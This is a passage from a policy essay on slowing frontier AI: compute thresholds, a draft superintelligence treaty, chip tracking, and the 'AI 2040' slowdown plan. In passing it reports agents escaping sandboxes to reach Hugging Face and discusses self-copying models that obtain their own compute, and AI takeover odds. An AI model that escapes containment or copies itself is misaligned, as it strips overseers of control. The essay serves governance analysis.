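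V4 is a borderline case. Its main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the higher EU threshold, but the law counts all training, and the several specialist models DeepSeek trained along the way could push the total over. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, but only after someone notices the model.

The frontier company has the full set of duties because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is a hundred times the EU's higher threshold and ten times California's. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's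 first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. But the unit that evaluates models started with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators also depend on the computing figures developers report, because no government has set up an independent way to check them.

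Most of the pressure to change the EU's threshold is to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and governments had asked for an update. One group of researchers recommends 10²⁶ FLOP. That would spare a small office a lot of work on ordinary models, but it would also exempt more developers just as better methods let them achieve more with each FLOP. The law allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold.

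Some sponsors of the American laws don't think such laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who sponsored the laws in New York, Illinois and California, call coordinated efforts to pace frontier development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They ask the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace that outsiders can verify, but these negotiations would not include unofficial developers.

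### What the draft treaty would forbid

The most detailed plan for covering everyone is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI. It includes the full text of a draft treaty that the US and China would lead. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing models.

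| Limit | Rule above the limit | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, any training run | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, any training run | Ban | 2 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | – |

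These times assume that the chips do fast, low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed. At the slower speed assumed elsewhere in this section, each would be about two and a half times as long.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3, and they expected models trained below that level with 2025 methods to be safe. The 10²² limit is high enough that a hobbyist training small models wouldn't cross it by accident. The 10²³ limit is for the 50 to 100 models that were already above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so the treaty can't stop people using them, but it might prevent large improvements.

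The draft explicitly covers accidents. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they believe they are doing. Each country would also set up a secure channel for researchers to report dangerous discoveries made by chance. This would help a frightened researcher in Byrnes's scenario if they recognised the discovery in time.

Under this treaty, the frontier company would have to stop training new general models at anything near its present scale, but could keep serving its existing ones from monitored data centres. The start-up could repeat V3's post-training without permission, since that would take only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and so could legally remove a model's safeguards. It could not legally repeat the extra training that DeepSeek used to turn V3's base model into R1, its reasoning model. That training cost $294,000,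 which at $2 per chip-hour suggests about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the amount at which the ban begins.

The hobbyist would not have to declare the sixteen chips, but a training run on them at 40% of full speed would become illegal without approval after about eighteen days. The inspectors who give approval work at declared facilities, so none would be there to see the run continue.

### Finding and watching the chips

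Under the plan, authorities would register the largest clusters first. They would have one day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. The treaty's text is less realistic because it requires countries to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days.

The schedule roughly matches how quickly clusters of each size could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips need about twelve days, and a hundred need 117. But the match is good only for the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 9,000 chips could pass the limit in a day and a third and reach nearly eight times it by the tenth day. The countries would have to know about such clusters before the treaty began, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

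Large data centres are easy to find because satellites can detect their buildings, power lines and waste heat. To find small clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews, informers and undercover purchases. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. The lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

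New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. Taiwan's political status complicates any treaty, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

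Inspectors would then have to check that registered chips were running old models, not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use, repeat a sample of the declared work, or slow the connections between chips until training became impractical. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, if the data centre's operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise the work. Training would be harder to hide on chips that count their own operations, but leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these chips and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

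If a country suspected a hidden project elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The treaty's executive council must approve the inspection. At first the council's only members are the US and China, and it decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious flaw in a treaty between countries that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues partly make up for it by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts and by promising asylum to whistleblowers.

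### States that refuse

According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the US alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only the US and China might last a couple of years before somebody else did. The treaty therefore has to restrain countries that never signed it. It would deny them AI chips and chip-making machines, then apply sanctions, and as a last resort permit sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A country that leaves would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones.

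The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent for a treaty on computing power. It probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it to build its own. Scher and colleagues accept that a similar record would not be good enough for AI, because they consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a nuclear war.

Force might work against a large data centre in a weak country, but using it against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to avoid. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but that promise wouldn't bind a country outside the treaty. Mistakes are also likely, because climate simulations and other scientific work can use as much power as AI training. Ansari found no published estimate of how often detection based on power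 use gives false alarms. Force is almost useless against a small hidden project, because the main difficulty is finding it.

### Why the limits would wear away

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed limit on computing protects people less each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes *D* FLOP when the treaty begins and that the computing needed falls by a factor *g* each year. By the waiting-time formula used earlier for small clusters, somebody could then train the model within the treaty's main limit after

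*t* = ln(*D* ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln(*g*)

years. The table shows the result for several guesses at *D*, which nobody knows.

| *g* | *D* = 10²⁶ | *D* = 10²⁷ | *D* = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 years | 38 years | 76 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 17 years | 34 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Scher and colleagues argue for the treaty using the lowest of the usual estimates, *g* = 3. In a solo essay on the subject, Scher expects *g* = 20, which would give 2.3 years for *D* = 10²⁷. Neither value gives anything near the decades that the treaty may have to last. The top two rows show what it would take to last that long.

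A developer who obeyed the treaty would first need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors approve only training methods on an official list, so they would refuse a run that depended on a new discovery. A hidden project would not seek approval, so only its hardware would limit it.

The council could keep lowering the limits, but the limit for small clusters is already only sixteen chips. To give the same protection, it would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years at *g* = 3, about fourteen months at *g* = 10, and about eight months at *g* = 60. After that, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. A lower limit also might not last. The head of the treaty's technical body can impose it immediately, but it lapses after thirty days unless both the US and China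 accept it.

### How much computing a new method takes

If researchers need large computers to find better methods, a limit on hardware might by itself slow algorithmic progress. Peter Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He identified 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of these models. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he calculated the total computing used in all the experiments they reported and the combined speed of the chips.

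Some of the most important ideas took very little computation to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The hobbyist's cluster could repeat them in under two hours. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. They could still need a lot of hardware, though. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

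Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have developed under various caps. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically unless they are very tight. The treaty allows twice as many chips as the eight-H100 cap, so it would presumably stop fewer than half of the improvements.

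If all the improvements were equally valuable and half of them never happened, ln(*g*) would halve and every duration in the table would double. At *g* = 3, the main limit would hold for 12.6 years instead of 6.3 if *D* is 10²⁷. This delay would be useful, but a few improvements matter far more than the rest, and one of them, the transformer, would have been well below either cap.

Caps may do more than Barnett's count suggests. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so finding a method takes more computing than demonstrating it. Barnett's count also leaves out the larger runs in which later teams confirm that a method works at scale. The computing used for new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical new method would take 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount at which the treaty's ban begins.

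On the other hand, researchers used large computers partly because they had them, and under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also concentrate on methods that suit small computers, the methods a hidden project needs most. Barnett's data do not settle this, because they come from a period when computing power was plentiful and exclude post-training and the private work of the closed laboratories. But they make it unwise to rely on a hardware limit to hold back the research that could undermine it.

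### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps people train models across scattered clusters, or produces better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

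Scher and colleagues think such supervision is practical because it would cover few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Supervising the few hundred would slow the laboratories more than it would slow an unknown outsider with a new idea. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The treaty could be extended to brain-like AI, but somebody would have to recognize the danger while the work still looked like an obscure academic pursuit.

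The proposed research ban would intrude considerably on researchers. A mathematician might need to ask an official whether a theorem about learning was legal to publish, and a person could lose a career because their expertise was in a banned field. Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing this one. They point to American law on nuclear secrets, which makes certain information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A gentler precedent is a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

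They answer the objection that such powers invite tyranny by arguing that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. That may be true, and it is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't stop officials from abusing a register of scientists. National law would have to limit what the agencies may collect and give courts the power to overrule them, and the draft leaves most of this open.

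Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that research restrictions would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. The treaty permits people to run existing models, which its drafters judged in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence. That judgment should be rechecked because OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks without help.

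### What would put restraint out of reach

*The Closing Window* uses the draft treaty as its model and examines what would stop governments from imposing something like it later. Barnett lists fifteen developments and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need less training; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can keep itself running |
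| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a less cooperative world |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

The developments in the top row all involve knowledge or files, which people can copy easily and nobody can reliably take back. Most of the reversible developments are decisions that a government could change after a frightening incident. So if governments wait until there is political support for restraint, the technical means of restraint may already be gone. Distributed training is also knowledge, but Barnett rates it less severely and suggests ways to hinder it, such as limiting the memory of unregistered clusters.

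A dangerous training run is much easier to stop than a dangerous model that has already been released. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips in a known place for weeks or months, and inspectors who arrive in time can switch them off. The finished model is a file of about a terabyte that runs on a few chips. People can run it anywhere, as often as they like, and the authorities have to stop all of them.

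Even keeping the model's weights private might not be enough. Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves intermediate versions. A company could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival country, because nobody knows how to verify that a model has been deleted everywhere. It might also have deliberately kept a copy. Barnett therefore thinks that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should immediately trigger monitoring of everything its developer runs. If the weights became public, the monitoring would have to extend to every small cluster, including those run by hobbyists.

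A model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a study by the think tank RAND that examines desperate measures, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

His argument depends on a broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous", which includes models that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, or that somebody could modify to do so. Under that definition, it is hard to be sure that none of today's open models is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's plan assumes that existing systems are not, and lets people keep running them. If that assumption is wrong, limits on training can't contain the dangerous models that are already available, though they can delay the next one.

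Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. He wants governments to trace chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries, build monitoring tools and require developers to disclose what their models can do. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing from cloud companies instead, because rented clusters are much easier to supervise than privately owned ones. But people would lose some privacy and independence, and academics and start-ups would need a large company's approval to do their work.

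### If the danger is overstated

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. They cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI ever outperforms people at everything.

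The argument can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a treaty, *r* the share of that risk the treaty removes, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the treaty. The treaty is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 10% and the treaty halves it, the treaty is worth up to 5% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. That is an enormous amount, and probably more than would be lost because of the treaty. If *p* is 0.1%, the treaty is worth up to 0.05%, and going several decades without the new medicines or cheaper energy that better AI might have produced could be a greater loss. Any risk that the treaty itself causes a war lowers its value further.

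The share *r* is as important to examine as *p*. A treaty that stopped the careful companies while a hidden project continued might remove little of the risk. But stopping the companies would slow any hidden project that relies on what they publish.

Mistakes in the treaty would be hard to correct because it has no end date and both the US and China must agree to loosen it. Either country might refuse because it benefits from the limits on the other. The draft names some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including several years of success in solving alignment problems, but leaves the details open. Exemptions for safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, would reduce the harm if the restrictions turned out to be unnecessary.

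Barnett's preparatory measures are easier to defend to someone who doubts the danger. A register of chips is a light burden compared with a ban on training, and a government that later decides the risk was small can stop using it. But the government can also keep the register for other purposes, and a country that has made its small laboratories dependent on a few cloud companies may find that hard to undo.

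## A negotiated slowdown to 2040

The draft treaty would stop large training runs, for decades if necessary. *AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, instead describes a deal under which AI would keep improving, but slowly enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, a nonprofit that also wrote *AI 2027*, calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* describes each year from 2027 to 2040, assuming that the US government decides wisely and that every other government follows its own interests.

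Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan with five others, put the chance of a small-team leap at about 3%. The plan fits that estimate, since nearly all its rules concern large data centres.

### How the deal would work

In the story, the US proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the document but isn't listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China's leaders have the same worries about AI as America's and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a deal could be good for China and still bad for the few people who rule it, because it would reduce their power over their citizens. Someone replied that losing the race to the US would endanger those rulers more.

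In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two governments begin by counting chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They can't trace about 1% of sales. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. All new training stops in the meantime. Companies can keep running their existing models, and devices in the data centres check that nobody is training a new one.

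These checks look feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install simple monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, says in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

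Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise together. The same companies as before, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train the models, and people all over the world can use them. In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising. Until about 2040, vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres, while AIs from other companies monitor them. Alexander describes connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for USB drives. These measures are far stricter than the sandboxes from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, but Alexander says they would not contain a superintelligence.

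Companies must publish almost all their research, but they keep their model weights and customers' conversations private. The member countries, called the Consortium, also try to get most AI progress from additional computing power instead of better methods, because nobody can take back a method once it leaks. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, 300 times as many as at the start of 2029. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's without killing many people. This is meant to stop either government from breaking the deal and using all these chips to race ahead.

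### Hidden state projects

The AI Futures Project expects governments to try to cheat. Alexander reports its estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for a hidden project. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could collect between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the US clear evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance of later discovery.

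In one branch of the story, China runs a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. A commenter was baffled that it would need more than ten years, because the racing companies had been about a year away from superintelligence when the deal stopped them.

The AI Futures Project answered that progress depends mainly on computing power, and that about half of the 200 million chips would have been doing AI research. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the speed of research were proportional to computing power, a year of the laboratories' work would take the hidden project 30 years. The estimate of a little over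 a decade is shorter, presumably because the hidden project can read everything that other researchers publish.

That answer is reasonable for language models, but the numbers are uncertain. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan, and they still report substantial uncertainty. A covert project with the median number of chips would be three times as large as the one in the story. The AI Futures Project is confident that no covert project would survive until 2040, partly because it expects AIs to have invented reliable lie detectors by then. One member puts the chance of that at about two in three. Even without lie detectors, the group thinks inspectors would very probably find a covert project of that size.

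A new method that needed much less compute would invalidate the estimate. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Byrnes estimates, 500,000 H100s could run five million of them at once. A state that had hidden chips to gain a modest advantage would then have a decisive advantage.

### Teams below the threshold

The draft treaty requires registration of any cluster above sixteen chips. In the story, the smallest holding that governments must account for is 175 times that size, and the hidden project is about 31,000 times that size. In Alexander's account, new AI chips would go only to licensed customers, so a small team might have trouble buying more, but the governments' count would not find the chips the team already had.

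Volunteers with ordinary computers are a smaller worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could organise that in secret. But both the estimate and the plan's whole approach to small developers assume current methods.

Alexander recognises the problem. He lists three main reasons for not stretching the slowdown over many decades, and one of them is that a dangerous AI may eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Any country could then hide enough chips, and no deal between governments that distrust each other could work. (The other reasons are that hidden state projects would have time to catch up and that treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.)

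The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of when this might happen. Suppose that a dangerous system takes all the computing that 500,000 chips can do in a year or two. If the computing needed falls by a factor *g* each year, sixteen chips could do the same job in the same time after

ln(31,250) ÷ ln(*g*)

years. That is 9.4 years if *g* is 3, 4.5 years if it is 10, and 2.5 years if it is 60. A slowdown of ten years is longer than all of these. So the plan protects people from basement projects only if it also slows the improvement of methods a good deal, and only if nobody finds the kind of shortcut that Byrnes expects.

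A small team could also ask the expert-level AIs to find the shortcut. The AI Futures Project relies on monitoring to stop people from using those AIs for secret AI research. This might work for models that companies run on their own servers, but it wouldn't work for older open models, which a team can run on its own chips.

### Whether to publish the research

Plan A's rule on publication caused the longest LessWrong argument about small developers. One critic quoted Byrnes's expectation that tens of thousands of parties could train a superintelligence once the right method was known, and argued that if researchers had to publish everything, all those parties would learn the method on the same day. The critic instead wanted to allow only people with security clearances to learn advanced techniques. Passing them on would be a serious crime, as it is for some military radar technology in the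 US, and American and Chinese officials would be stationed permanently in each other's laboratories.

A defender of the plan replied that compulsory publication would discourage companies from looking for better methods, because they can't make much money from a method they can't keep secret. The critic answered that most advances in AI came from people who gave them away, including the Google researchers who published the transformer.

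The critic seems right about academics and hobbyists, who matter most here. A company might lose interest in research that its competitors could copy, but academics publish for recognition and hobbyists for fun, so neither group was counting on secrecy. One commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, has since conceded in a podcast that regulation must be the main way to slow methods, "instead of just trusting the transparency to do enough on this."

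The objection to secrecy is that it favours hidden state projects. If both governments had officials in every laboratory, both would hear about a cheap method, and each could run it without the other knowing. They would also have far more hidden chips than any private group. The critic agreed that this would be very bad and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but still preferred two governments having the method to everybody having it. A member of the project added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. He was open to a stricter rule if governments were willing to impose it and could limit the harm.

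Invented numbers can illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that under secrecy there is a 20% chance that somebody finds a cheap method within ten years, and that ten projects then get it, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is 20% × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8%. Now suppose that publication halves the chance of discovery but gives the method to 10,000 builders, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If the method is found, at least one of them will almost certainly cause a disaster, so the overall chance is about 10%. With these numbers, publication would have to cut the chance of discovery by more than about 60% to be safer than secrecy. If secrets leaked anyway, as they often do, the case for publication would be stronger.

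The plan concedes that a new kind of AI, once discovered, would be immediately available to any covert project. It therefore asks governments to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training exercises, software designed for particular chips, and methods that help only at large scale. This may be easier than it sounds if most past gains depended on scale, as the MIT study of algorithmic progress suggests. But steering companies this way would not protect against a method whose advantage is that it works at small scale.

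A middle option is to let outside auditors examine the research without making it public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluator METR, prefers full publication and describes auditing as a more limited and less flexible substitute. It warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems. But auditing looks better than publication for preventing accidents by unofficial developers, because auditors could warn a company about a dangerous method without teaching it to thousands of others.

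### Who decides what is too dangerous

Somebody would have to decide which methods to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes over this, and cites an example from the plan itself. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with an AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. The method could be worth a lot of money, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and the tests are less informative if a model can pick up new abilities afterwards. A frantic international discussion follows.

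The example resembles the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Under the plan's rules, every small team could read the results while governments were still arguing. A team with sixteen chips could start using the method immediately, but a large company would have to wait for permission because inspectors watch its data centres.

Another commenter wrote a story about how the rules might fail even among large companies. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. The American agency in charge has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. The Europeans and two American companies have already copied the method by the time the agency raises the matter with India. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis.

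The commenter concluded that governments could at most halve the rate at which methods improve. At half the rate, the waits for a sixteen-chip team double to about 19, 9 and 5 years. If *g* is now 10, a team could match the hidden state project in about 2039.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

A slowdown also builds up the resources for a faster race later. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that the plan's growing stock of chips would make the pause unstable. If one project secretly broke the rules in the 2030s, it might have a superintelligence within a week. More and more companies and countries would have enough chips and software to attempt this.

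Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, the racers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. He therefore wants governments to be able to destroy any data centre built after the deal. The threat should work against chips if each side believes the other would carry it out.

Such threats do not work against ideas. Under the plan, companies may investigate a dangerous method as long as they publish it, and the Consortium then decides whether anyone may use it. Davidson points out that a cheat could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. These methods are the more useful of the two stockpiles for an unofficial developer, which has no share in the giant data centres of the 2030s but could read a public list of the most powerful methods that careful companies had agreed not to use.

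A LessWrong commenter expected a government ban on publication to create a different backlog. Researchers would keep working privately and release years of results when the ban ended. Progress would then jump, and any safety measures developed in the meantime would have to handle all the new work at once. Open publication avoids this jump, but it lets everyone use the ideas sooner.

Some participants preferred to limit chips instead. One thought letting methods improve while severely restricting the supply of computing power might gain 15 to 30 years. Another proposed destroying the chip factories, their machines and many of the existing chips. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to negotiate again if the first deal failed. A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would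 give their owner a much larger advantage in a world where nobody else had any.

The commenter replied that AI chips probably break after about five years of use, so a hidden project would run out of them. If so, closing the factories would eventually stop small clusters too, without inspectors having to find them. Plan A has no comparable mechanism. But methods would keep improving while the old chips lasted. In five years, the computing needed for a given ability would fall 243-fold if *g* were 3 and 100,000-fold if it were 10, so the last working gaming computers might be enough. Closing the factories would also deprive everyone else of new computers, or at least of fast ones.

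### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the plan appeared, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios describes the aim as an international framework that could throttle development.

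SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies that build frontier models, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324 and named OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as another signatory. Senior people in an industry rarely ask for the means to restrain it. They may gain from a slowdown that preserves their lead, but many of them could lose a lot of money if investors reacted badly.

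Public officials have mostly responded with words. In early August Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of state AI laws, called the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot to us all". Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page summary for policymakers in September, and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. None of this has led to monitoring devices being installed in data centres. The November rule on rented chips does slow Chinese companies, but the US imposed it without any agreement, and it does not commit American companies to anything.

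Nobody from a hobby project or a quiet start-up had a reason to sign the statement, and a slowdown that applies only to the signatories' companies could make matters worse. Axios calls these companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. All the laboratories might be better off if everyone slowed down, but any one that stops alone loses its lead to the others. If several careful companies stopped together, the companies that publish open models, which are three to eight months behind, could catch up within a year and release an equally powerful model to everybody.

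Plan A answers this objection fairly well for large developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot need big data centres, and inspectors would watch theirs as closely as OpenAI's. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies have blamed delays on better safeguards against distillation, which gives his argument some support.

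The same reasoning covers small developers who depend on published models and methods, but not one who is trying something new, and a long pause would give such a developer more time. One LessWrong commenter preferred no pause for a related reason, arguing that governments can supervise two leading laboratories quite easily, but not a dozen on three continents, and certainly not thousands of companies with the necessary hardware. Plan A deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up, to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. That reduces the risk of a dictatorship, but having more builders creates more chances for one to fail. The project would answer that these companies would all work under inspection, with better safety methods than anyone has now.

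### What waiting would cost

Hamamoto reproduces Eli Lifland's comparison of the possible plans. Lifland is a co-author of *AI 2040*. The chances of avoiding a takeover are his own estimates, and the last column gives the range among five *AI 2040* authors.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
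| B | The US sabotages China's AI and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US gains time through domestic rules and export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | The companies race | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A beats the plans below it. Kokotajlo seems more hopeful, citing a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. Both helped write the plan they are judging. Someone who thinks racing is fairly safe will see much less to gain from waiting.

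Waiting has a price, because superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. All of them will die within about a century if nothing changes, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance of catastrophe is *P*, building it increases life expectancy as long as

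(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *P* below about 97%.

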